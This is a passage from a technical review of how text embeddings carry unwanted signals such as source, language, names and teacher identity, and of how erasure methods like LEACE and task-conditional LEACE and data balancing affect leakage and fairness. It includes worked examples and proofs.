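$$z_0^\top B_z^\top B_z z_1 \;+\; c_0^\top B_c^\top B_c c_1 \;+\; \text{cross terms},$$

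and only the first term measures shared content. In the example, the two tweets score 24, of which 25 comes from their shared source and −1 from their different topics. The two immigration texts score only 6.

Fan and colleagues trace the signal to how encoders are trained. A batch of contrastive training examples often comes from a single source, so training rarely requires the encoder to match texts from different sources. Multilingual encoders learn from translations, but they also learn from large amounts of single-language text, which tends to push embeddings of different languages apart.

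Researchers who cluster embeddings usually assume that each cluster contains texts on similar topics. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) proves this for a simple model in which the probability of each word depends only on the document's mix of topics. In real documents, word choice also depends on the conventions of the source they appeared in.

### Removing a source or language that the researcher knows

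Fan and colleagues measured how much these signals matter by removing them and repeating the searches and clustering. They used LEACE, a method that changes embeddings as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to identify the source. Unlike centring, LEACE applies the same transformation to every text, so researchers need source labels to fit it but can then use it on texts whose source is unknown.

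Fan and colleagues clustered the embeddings of newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, which experts had sorted into the same 21 policy topics. They then measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Their other tests paired documents about the same event: summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis, Oyez and Wikipedia; news stories in English and other languages; and summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For these they measured recall@1, the share of searches in which the matching document ranked first. They tested ten encoders, and the table gives the results for one, the multilingual E5-base.

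| Test | Measure | Before | After removing source or language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspaper articles | Purity | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| Executive orders and newspaper articles | Purity | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Recall@1 | 0.188 | 0.341 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | Recall@1 | 0.575 | 0.758 |
| News stories, English and other languages | Recall@1 | 0.466 | 0.601 |
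| Swiss cases, German and French | Recall@1 | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | Recall@1 | 0.821 | 0.979 |

Scores improved for almost every encoder and test, though sometimes only slightly, as when the purity of E5-small's clusters of orders and articles rose from 0.289 to 0.290. The gains were largest where the removed signal had lowered scores most. For example, German and French summaries of the same decision were far apart, while French and Italian ones were already close. Encoders that had not learned several languages still scored poorly. MiniLM's recall@1 between German and Italian rose only from 0.003 to 0.023, because removing a language signal cannot make an encoder understand that language.

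These figures may be slightly too favorable, since Fan and colleagues tested the transformation on the same documents they fitted it to. To check whether it harmed the embeddings for other purposes, they fitted it on one collection and applied it to unrelated legal searches, news searches and sentence-similarity tests. Most scores rose or fell by less than 0.01.

The direction of greatest variation in the embeddings often reflects source or language. In the Swiss summaries, it separated German from French almost perfectly. Fan and colleagues found that removing the labelled signal helped more when this direction accounted for a larger share of the variation (a correlation of 0.79). But deleting the direction itself gave uneven results, sometimes worse than doing nothing, and sharply reduced scores on the unrelated legal searches, evidently because the direction fitted on one collection carried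 useful content in others.

The method needs a label for every document it is fitted on, and enough documents per label. It did not improve searches among English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work that used LEACE to remove language from multilingual search, with mixed results. They suggest that matching a short query to a long document may benefit less than matching two documents. They did not try adding cross-source pairs to the encoder's training data, which would address the cause more directly.

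### Removing a source that nobody recorded

Collections often lose their source labels as people copy and merge them. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the embeddings alone are enough to identify the signal to remove. They used six collections and ten encoders, fitting every method on one part of a collection and measuring leakage on another.

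Their simplest method deleted the direction of greatest variation. Another ran k-means on the embeddings and gave the clusters to LEACE as guessed source labels. They chose the number of clusters using a standard measure of cluster separation, so the researcher did not need to know the number of sources. The table compares these methods with LEACE fitted on the true labels. The leakage rows give the AUC of a new linear probe for source or language, and recall@10 is the share of searches that found the matching document in the top ten results.

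| Collection and encoder | Measure | Unchanged | One direction deleted | Guessed labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, three languages, E5-small | Leakage | 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| | Recall@10 | 0.492 | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| US cases, three sources, E5-small | Leakage | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.699 | 0.615 |
| | Recall@10 | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| US cases, three sources, MiniLM | Leakage | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.611 |
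| | Recall@10 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.749 |

For the Swiss cases, labels guessed by clustering worked as well as true ones because the clusters matched the three languages. LEACE computes the same transformation when given the same labels, so the result shows only that clustering found the languages.

Kiepura and colleagues found two separate reasons for failure. One is that deleting a single direction can remove too little, because the average embeddings of three languages generally form a triangle, which has two dimensions. When they deleted a second direction from the Swiss embeddings, leakage fell from 0.906 to 0.634 and recall@10 rose from 0.897 to 0.968.

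The method can also fail by removing the wrong information. On a version of the US cases with only two sources, k-means correctly chose two clusters for both encoders. E5-small's clusters largely matched the sources, but MiniLM's were almost unrelated to them, and its leakage AUC was 0.34 higher than with true labels. Deleting more directions does not reliably fix this, because the source is not among the main patterns in MiniLM's embeddings. Kiepura and colleagues needed the true labels to tell which kind of failure had occurred, so someone without labels still has no reliable way to check whether the method has worked.

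They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They gave LEACE the 32 features most closely related to the k-means clusters. This often reduced leakage more than the simpler methods did, mostly because it altered the embeddings more. Deleting enough of the main directions of variation to alter the embeddings by the same amount reduced average leakage even further. On legal searches from other collections, the autoencoder version's broad changes lowered a standard 0-to-1 score of ranking quality by 0.007 to 0.020, while changes confined to a few directions generally had little effect. Fan and colleagues, however, found that deleting just one direction sharply lowered scores on legal searches.

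Less leakage did not always mean better search or clustering. Deleting one direction from the Swiss embeddings nearly doubled recall@10, even though a probe could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.906. On the policy documents, the autoencoder version had the lowest leakage of the methods that used no labels (0.713), but its clusters matched the topics less well than those of the simpler methods (purity of 0.263 versus about 0.32).

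The linear probe also missed much of the remaining signal. After LEACE with true labels, it identified the language of a Swiss summary with an AUC of 0.577, while a small neural network reached 0.923. For the US sources, the AUCs were 0.615 and 0.880. Search improves anyway, probably because similarity scores depend heavily on where each group's average lies and much less on the subtler patterns a neural network can use. The remaining signal is therefore acceptable if the only goal is better search, but not if the source must be hidden. Kiepura and colleagues tested only language and source, so their results may not carry over to style, authorship or demographic attributes, which may not be among the main patterns in an embedding.

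### Names of people and places

A name can also act as a contextual signal, since stories about different people may have the same plot. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) tested 19 encoders with three very short stories. In the original, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same, described in different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Eighteen encoders rated the third story as closer to the original than the second was. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, gave the third a similarity score of 0.808 and the second 0.741. Only Google's Gemini encoder rated the second story as closer, by 0.864 to 0.848.

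The story with the opposite plot also repeats more of the original's wording, so names were not the only difference. Manchanda and Shivaswamy therefore wrote 50 sets of three short texts and tested each encoder both with conflicting names and with the same names throughout. They used AUC to measure how well each encoder separated pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. With conflicting names, 18 encoders scored between 0.04 and 0.28, far worse than guessing, and Gemini scored 0.58. With identical names, all 19 scored between 0.77 and 1.00. The encoders could therefore distinguish the meanings, but names affected the embeddings more than meaning did.

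The names in these texts were deliberately chosen to conflict with the meaning, which is rare in ordinary text. In a broader test on film and book summaries, Manchanda and Shivaswamy made 20 copies of each summary with random person and country names, then compared the copies with one another. If names had no effect, the average similarity would be 1. For the films it ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 depending on the encoder. Some encoders give nearly all texts high scores, so a figure near 1 does not mean that an encoder is less sensitive to names. GTE-large averaged 0.948 on the films, but its AUC on the conflicting names was only 0.206. The effect persisted when all the replacement names came from one country, so it does not depend on cultural differences between names.

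As a remedy, they had a language model delete the names of people, places and organisations before encoding the text. Texts that differ only in those names then become identical and get the same embedding. On the 50 sets, every encoder's AUC rose to between 0.80 and 1.00.

The gains were smaller on more ordinary tasks. For 608 pairs of sentences containing a person's name, the AUC for recognising paraphrases rose for all 19 encoders, by 0.001 to 0.055. Another task scored machine-written summaries by their similarity to human ones. The rank correlation between these scores and human ratings rose for 17 encoders but fell for GTE-large (from 0.351 to 0.338) and Voyage-3-lite (from 0.359 to 0.322). Names may matter in this task, since a news summary should name the right person. Manchanda and Shivaswamy accept that their method doesn't suit texts in which identity matters, and they tested only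 English.

Even with names deleted, a character's gender would often still be obvious, because the instructions left "he" and "she" in place. Feng and colleagues found that French grammar can reveal gender even without those words.

### The question and the teacher in scores for pupils' answers

Context can affect both the text and the grades that a downstream model learns from. Borchers and colleagues separate what students wrote from how their teachers grade. The answers come from ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics where teachers grade written explanations from 0 to 4, with no compulsory scoring guide. The researchers began with about 1.58 million records from 10,000 students, then removed answers that contained no letters, had fewer than ten words or consisted only of images, along with teachers whose grades never varied. This left 30,585 answers by 2,648 students,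 graded by 99 teachers. The filtering favoured students who write more.

They trained a linear model on the earlier answers, using different combinations of inputs, and tested it on the latest 20%. The "teacher prior" is a running average of the grades a teacher has given. The AUC measures how well the model separates grades above the median from those below it.

| Information given to the model | AUC | 95% interval |
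|---|---|---|
| Question embedding | 0.560 | 0.542–0.576 |
| Response embedding, centred | 0.590 | 0.573–0.606 |
| Response embedding minus question embedding | 0.617 | 0.602–0.634 |
| Response embedding | 0.626 | 0.611–0.641 |
| Response and question embeddings | 0.632 | 0.618–0.648 |
| Teacher prior | 0.799 | 0.787–0.812 |
| Teacher prior and centred response embedding | 0.813 | 0.801–0.825 |
| Teacher prior and response embedding | 0.815 | 0.804–0.827 |

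The teacher's past grades predicted new grades far better than the answers did, and adding the answers to those grades raised the AUC by only 0.016. The question alone predicted grades slightly better than chance. A scoring model given the teacher's identity could therefore look accurate while making little use of what the pupil wrote.

It is less clear that the teacher prior measures leniency, which is how Borchers and colleagues generally interpret it. Schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random, so a high average may reflect a strong class rather than a lenient teacher, and the model cannot separate the two. The study also did not train a probe to identify the teacher from the embeddings, so it shows that grades depend on the teacher, but not that the embeddings leak the teacher's identity.

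Borchers and colleagues then looked at answers on which the models disagreed, using a cut-off that produced as many disagreements as possible, over 1,800 in total. In about 1,410 of these, both models that used the teacher prior predicted a correct answer and the model that used only the response did not. Two researchers read about 300 of the cases and found that teachers had sometimes given credit for very little, such as "I don't know I just kinda did it". In another 60 cases, both models that used the response predicted a correct answer but the teacher's history suggested an incorrect one. Borchers and colleagues suggest showing these answers to teachers, because the grading history may be hiding good reasoning.

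#### What adjusting for the teacher does

The study also adjusts the embeddings to remove patterns associated with the question or the teacher. Besides centring, it mentions orthogonalization, better known as residualization. This method fits a regression to predict each number in the embedding from the unwanted variable, then keeps only the part the regression fails to predict. In the example below, the embedding is a single number that tracks how fully the answer explains its reasoning.

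| Answer | Teacher's past average | Embedding | Predicted from the teacher | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The regression line predicts each teacher's average embedding, and the residuals are uncorrelated with that prediction. Centring by teacher would give the same result here, because the line passes through both teachers' averages. Residualization can also handle variables that are not groups, such as answer length.

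Answers 2 and 3 explain their reasoning equally fully, but answer 3 scores higher after the adjustment. The adjustment has removed an irrelevant difference if the first teacher's pupils write fuller answers because that teacher hands out a template, but it has removed part of what the model should measure if they do so because they understand more mathematics. The calculation is the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the embeddings, such as grades from someone who doesn't know the class.

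#### Whether more coordinates mean a clearer model

The linear model in the study is a lasso, which chooses weights $w$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j}|w_j| .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ sets many weights to zero, so the model ignores those coordinates of the embedding. The model kept 18 of the 384 coordinates before the adjustment and 40 after. Borchers and colleagues see this increase as a sharper and more interpretable signal. They argue that the teacher's history had been absorbing variation that overlaps with the content of the answers.

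The count is weak evidence for that. The coordinates have no set meanings, so a reader has more to explain when a model uses 40 of them. The count also depends on how the encoder arranges its information. In the invented example where the sum of two numbers tracks essay quality, a model needs both coordinates. If the encoder stored the sum and the difference instead, it would hold the same information, but the model would need only the sum. The count also changes with $\lambda$, which the study chose by cross-validation.

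The AUCs do not support the interpretation either. The study gives no separate AUC for the orthogonalized embeddings, but the centred response embedding did worse than the original when each was used alone (0.590 against 0.626) and no better when each was combined with the teacher prior (0.813 against 0.815). The target is the teacher's own grade, so removing clues to the teacher should lower the AUC. But the AUC would also fall if centring had removed evidence of understanding.

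Borchers and colleagues also say that the adjusted models generalise better across teachers. Their test set does not test this, because it contains later answers rather than answers graded by teachers the model had never encountered. They could test it by training the models on some teachers' grades and evaluating them on other teachers' grades. To test interpretability, they could refit the lasso on different samples to see whether it keeps the same coordinates, and ask people to read high- and low-scoring answers on each coordinate and say what distinguishes them.

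## What can be proved about removing a signal

A low probe score shows only that one classifier failed to find an attribute. Some erasure methods give a stronger result, changing a set of embeddings so that no linear probe can predict the attribute from that set. Fan et al. and Kiepura et al. used one of these methods, LEACE, to remove source and language. The mathematics behind LEACE also sets limits on every method of this kind and helps to predict what added training texts can change.

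### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribute linearly guarded when no linear probe predicts it with a lower average loss than a constant guess, such as giving every writer a 50% chance of being a woman. This must be true for every convex loss function, including the usual ones for linear and logistic regression. The paper proves that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when the average embedding is the same in every group.

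Suppose first that every group has the same average embedding. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average embedding, so its average output is the same for every group. With a convex loss, replacing each output in a group with the group's average output never increases the average loss. The probe therefore can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

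Now suppose that the averages differ. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average embeddings of the two groups and $p$ the share of texts from the first group. Take a logistic probe whose weights are all zero, so that it gives every text the probability $p$. The slope of its average loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

which is zero only if the averages are equal. Otherwise a small change of the weights in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess.

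This result lets a researcher use a formula to enforce a claim about infinitely many probes, but it concerns only averages. If every A speaker scores 0, while half of the B speakers score 1 and half score −1, the averages match, yet a cut-off of 0.5 selects only B speakers. Nonlinear probes can also find the attribute when the averages match, as in the earlier example, where A essays at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and B essays at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both average (0, 0).

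A linear downstream model can make such a hidden signal detectable again. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a similar arrangement. A linear classifier with four categories can give each corner its own category, so anyone who sees the category knows the group. They proved that a classifier with only two categories cannot leak the group in this way, provided that the probes can express only two levels of confidence. This guarantee does not cover an essay scorer with several score bands.

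### How LEACE works

Many changes would make the group averages equal, including replacing every embedding with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest one, measured by the average squared distance that the embeddings move:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x-\mu) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings, and subtracting it centres the data. The matrix $W$ "whitens" the centred data, rescaling and rotating it until its coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the whitened group averages differ, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The result is the part of the embedding that carries the linear signal, which LEACE subtracts.

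With two groups, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction is a linear guess at the text's group, and LEACE subtracts $\delta$ in proportion to it.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-point example that is easy to work through by hand. Suppose each point is an essay described by two numbers, the first reflecting quality and the second reflecting quality plus a habit of phrasing.

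| Essay | First language | Embedding | Value of the fraction | After LEACE | Second number set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 2) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | B | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | A | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | B | (−1, −2) | −0.5 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The A essays average (0, 1) and the B essays (0, −1), so $\delta = (0, 2)$, and $\mu$ is (0, 0). The two numbers have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, which gives

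$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta = 4 .$$

The fraction is therefore half the difference between the second number and the first. For essay 1 it is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × (0, 2) from (1, 2) leaves (1, 1). Essays 1 and 2 end up identical, as do essays 3 and 4, so no probe of any kind can distinguish the languages here.

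Setting the second number to 0 would also hide the language, but it would move the essays by an average squared distance of 2 instead of 1. LEACE moves them less because it keeps the part of the second number that the first one predicts.

This advantage matters less when someone trains a new model on the erased embeddings. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that two erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if the new model is linear and trained without a penalty on its weights. In the example, a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the LEACE embeddings gives the same scores as one with weights of 1 and 0 on the other version. Making the smallest possible change is still useful when a developer keeps an existing downstream model or trains a new one with a penalty, such as the lasso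 that Borchers and colleagues used on pupils' answers.

The guarantee also covers only the texts used to fit the eraser. With new texts, the estimated averages are slightly wrong and a little of the signal survives. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a rough upper limit for what a linear probe could then achieve,

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\,n\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

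where $d$ is the length of the embedding, $n$ the number of texts used for fitting and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers and two groups of equal size, the limit is 0.74 with 5,000 texts and 0.58 with 50,000. A real probe would do worse, because it would have to estimate the direction of the leftover signal from its own data.

### What the task label reveals on its own

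Suppose that human raters judge 70% of A speakers' essays strong and 40% of B speakers' essays strong. Anyone who knows the rating can then guess the writer's language without an embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation. To find its AUC, draw one essay from each group and guess that the stronger one is by the A speaker. The A essay is strong and the B essay weak in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of draws, and the guess is right. The reverse happens in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, and the guess is wrong. In the other 46% the ratings match and the guess is right half the time, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. In general,

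$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{label}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\beta| ,$$

where $\beta$ is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels, here 0.3.

He and colleagues proved that no probe can exceed this figure when the embedding reveals nothing about the group beyond the label. An AUC of 0.70 would therefore prove that the embedding does reveal something more about the group. An AUC of 0.60 would be inconclusive, because a probe can score below this limit and still tell A from B among equally good essays.

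Conditional AUC measures that ability directly. It compares only essays with the same label, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{w} v_w\, \mathrm{AUC}_w , \qquad v_w = \frac{n_{w1}\,n_{w0}}{\sum_u n_{u1}\,n_{u0}} ,$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_w$ is the probe's AUC among essays with label $w$, and $n_{w1}$ and $n_{w0}$ count the A and B essays with that label. With 100 essays per group there are 70 × 40 = 2,800 pairs of strong essays and 30 × 60 = 1,800 pairs of weak ones, so the strong essays get 61% of the weight. If the probe's AUC is 0.8 among strong essays and 0.6 among weak ones, the conditional AUC is 0.72. The ordinary AUC also includes the pairs with different labels, which make up 54% of the total here, and so it mixes conditional leakage with imputation. A probe with no access to anything beyond the label has a conditional AUC of 0.5.

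### Why the two goals conflict

An eraser can be designed to make embeddings linearly guarded over all texts together (global guardedness) or separately within each label. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if the label and the attribute are associated, embeddings cannot be guarded in both ways and still let a linear model tell the labels apart by their average embeddings.

To see the difficulty, suppose the first number of each embedding is 1 for a strong essay and 0 for a weak one, and the second is 1 for an A speaker and 0 for a B speaker. The groups are the same size, and the rates of strong essays are again 70% and 40%.

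| Essay | Embedding | After global erasure | After erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, A | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.5) | (1, 0.64) |
| Strong, B | (1, 0) | (1.15, 0.5) | (1, 0.64) |
| Weak, A | (0, 1) | (−0.15, 0.5) | (0, 0.33) |
| Weak, B | (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.5) | (0, 0.33) |

The group averages are (0.7, 1) and (0.4, 0). Deleting the second number would leave averages of 0.7 and 0.4, and a linear probe could still use the difference. LEACE, which aims at the global target, therefore lowers the first number for every A speaker and raises it for every B speaker until both groups average 0.55. Among strong essays, A speakers now have 0.85 and B speakers 1.15, so anyone who knows the rating can tell the speaker's language perfectly from the first number. A model that used that number as its score would also mark A speakers 0.3 lower than B speakers for equally good work.

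The proof splits the covariance between an embedding $x$ and the group $z$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{within labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0)}_{\text{through the label}} .$$

Here $q$ is the share of strong essays. For strong and weak essays respectively, $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the covariances between embedding and group, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the shares of A speakers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average embeddings. Global guardedness makes the left side zero. The last term is nonzero if the label is associated with the group and $m_1$ and $m_0$ differ. The within-label part must then cancel it, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero.

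More sophisticated erasers face the same conflict. Holstege et al. designed one that deletes the attribute while exactly preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the task label, but the equation shows that preserving this covariance forces it to keep a within-label signal. He et al. proved a version for complete independence, which nonlinear erasers aim for. If an embedding is independent of the group but still informative about a label associated with the group, it must reveal something about the group once the label is known.

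Removing the signal mainly affects a linear scoring model's comparisons between groups. In the table, the gap between a strong A essay and a weak B essay shrinks from 1 to 0.7, while the gap between a strong B essay and a weak A essay grows to 1.3. He et al. predicted the damage from this shift by assuming that scores within each combination of group and label follow a normal distribution. If the AUC for strong against weak essays starts at 0.86, the same shift lowers it to 0.77 for strong A essays against weak B essays and raises it to 0.92 for strong B essays against weak A essays. The first pairing is more common because A speakers write most of the strong essays and B speakers most of the weak ones, so the overall AUC falls to 0.83.

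### An eraser that works within each label

Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes the within-label covariances $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the rest. It uses the same formula as LEACE, except that $P$ now covers up to two directions, one for each label. Fitting it requires texts with both the task label and the attribute, but the developer then applies the same transformation to every text without needing either.

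In the last column of the table, A and B essays with the same rating have identical embeddings. The second number is now the share of A speakers among essays with that rating, which is 0.64 for strong essays and 0.33 for weak ones. The embedding now contains exactly as much information about the writer's language as the rating does, and a linear probe can reach an AUC of 0.65.

The experiments all used images, although the proofs apply to any embedding. For the main test, He and colleagues took 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. They split the data by patient and trained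 the probes on different patients from those used to fit the eraser.

| AUC on new patients | Unchanged | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all images, best probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, conditional on diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, conditional on diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
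| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the best probe scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, so comparing the two would have shown no excess leakage. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771. In this experiment, task-conditional LEACE left about the same conditional leakage but recovered three quarters of the accuracy the linear model had lost.

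Much of the conditional signal was nonlinear, which neither eraser removes. Part of the linear signal came from fitting the eraser on too few examples, since each round had only about 100 patients with a tube and no collapsed lung. The results matched the theorem's prediction when He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they released. A linear probe's AUC within the two diagnosis groups was then 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version.

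The gain depends on how strongly the label and the attribute are associated. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with four encoders on 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in comparisons between groups. Across all 85 pairs, the reduction was small and not statistically significant after correction for testing twelve hypotheses.

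They also tried residualization, which for a two-group attribute amounts to centring, but it made conditional leakage worse on the X-rays. A neural network's conditional AUC for the chest tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unchanged embeddings, depending on the encoder. The method shifts every image with a tube by the same amount. That shift includes the part of the difference between the groups that comes from the diagnosis, so it pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis. Adjusting response embeddings for a pupil's teacher could have a similar effect if teachers' classes differ in ability, but nobody has tested this on the mathematics answers.

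An experiment on text gives some indirect support. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from embeddings of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. The typical difference between men and women in how often the model recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the model on the erased embeddings. Gender and profession are associated in these biographies, so the refitted model plausibly used a gender signal present within professions.

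One drawback of erasing within labels is that it treats every difference between groups with the same label as leakage. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, point out that if one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease, forcing the groups to look alike hides a real difference. Similarly, if speakers of European languages write better essays within each of Gayed's three coarse TOEFL bands, a task-conditional eraser would remove part of what the test is supposed to measure.

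### What follows for augmentation

Adding texts can remove the association between label and group from a training set. With 100 essays per group, adding 30 strong essays by B speakers and 30 weak essays by A speakers gives each group 70 strong essays and 60 weak ones. Within this set, the label is unrelated to the writer's language. The ceiling therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.5, and the term that passes through the label disappears from the covariance equation.

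The within-label terms remain because a frozen encoder still responds to the same cues. Unless the difference came from biased ratings, the pupils the model eventually scores will also still have the old rates of 70% and 40%, so the ceiling for them is still 0.65.

Balancing changes what an eraser removes. When the association between group and label is zero, the difference between the group averages consists only of within-label differences, so LEACE fitted on the balanced set removes those. In the example with ratings and languages, it would delete the second number and leave the first alone, and strong essays by A and B speakers would again become identical. With real embeddings the removal is less complete, because LEACE removes a weighted average of the within-label differences. If the cues to first language differ between strong and weak essays, some of them survive.

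Parikh and colleagues proved a related result about moving between populations. Suppose that the rate of positive labels in each group changes, but the distribution of embeddings for each label within each group does not. An embedding that is independent of the group within each label remains so, but one that is independent of the group overall generally does not, because the new rates change the mixture of strong and weak essays in each group. Overall independence achieved on a balanced training set therefore may not hold in use, but within-label independence will hold if the cues themselves do not change.

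Balanced data can still make the downstream model fairer. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, predicted professions from frozen embeddings of about 257,000 biographies. They discarded biographies from the larger gender group in each profession, which achieves the same balance as adding texts to the smaller group. The difference between men and women in how often the model recognised their true profession fell from 16.0 to 9.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. Balancing only the total numbers of men and women barely reduced the difference, to 15.6 points. Because the encoder was frozen, the smaller gap must have come from a downstream model that relied less on gender.

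No comparable theorem covers retraining the encoder on balanced data. Training can change every embedding, and nothing in it forces the group averages to be equal. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested balancing on models that recognise what people are doing in photographs. When they balanced men and women within each activity, a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender from the human labels fell from 68% to 54%, close to chance, but accuracy from the model's own outputs fell only from 77% to 75%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up things nobody had labelled. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often beside women than men, the model can associate children with cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook. The balanced set was also 40% smaller, which made the model less accurate, so balance was not the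 only difference between the two models. Elazar and Goldberg found a similar result for text, where their probes could still predict race from encoders trained on perfectly balanced tweets.

A claim that augmentation has removed a signal from a retrained encoder needs evidence from a new probe, scored by conditional AUC. An eraser fitted to the old encoder will not work on the new one, because retraining changes the group averages and covariances that the eraser relies on.

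## Retraining the encoder on texts that reveal little about the writer

In *Bigger Data or Fairer Data?*, Sha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether an encoder leaks less after further training on student forum posts that gave few clues to the writer's gender or first language. They measured leakage, accuracy and fairness before and after this training.

### The posts and the models

The posts came from course forums at Monash University in Australia. Sha and colleagues dropped posts of fewer than five words, which left 228,903. They knew each writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language. Teaching staff labelled 3,703 posts as being about course content, such as a question on regression, or about something else, such as a deadline. About 63% were about content. The researchers set aside another 11,260 posts for the probe and could choose texts for extra training from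 the remaining 213,940.

The encoder was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to predict hidden words. The downstream model was a logistic regression that used BERT's embeddings to predict whether a post was about course content. The probe, also a logistic regression, predicted the writer's group. ABROCA measured how differently the downstream model performed for the two groups. The probe used the same 11,260 posts for every version of the encoder.

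### Building a seed set

To find posts that reveal little about the writer, the method uses a model that predicts the writer's group. Sha and colleagues trained this model on a seed set of 500 of the labelled posts, which they selected to avoid two kinds of bias. They took their measures of both biases from Yan, Kao and Ferrara (2020), who found in *Fair Class Balancing* that common ways of balancing a dataset can make models less fair.

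Distribution bias is the difference between two groups in how often a label occurs:

$$D(y) = \Pr(Y=y \mid G=1) - \Pr(Y=y \mid G=0),$$

where $Y$ is the type of post and $G$ the writer's group. If 70% of posts by first-language speakers are about course content, compared with 55% of posts by second-language speakers, $D$ is 0.15. This is the quantity $\beta$ in the formula for what a label reveals on its own. In the seed set it is 0.

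Hardness bias means that one group's posts are harder to classify than the other's. A simple measure of hardness is the share of a post's $k$ nearest neighbours that have a different label:

$$\mathrm{kDN}(x) = \frac{\left|\{\,y \in \mathrm{kNN}(x) : t(y) \neq t(x)\,\}\right|}{k},$$

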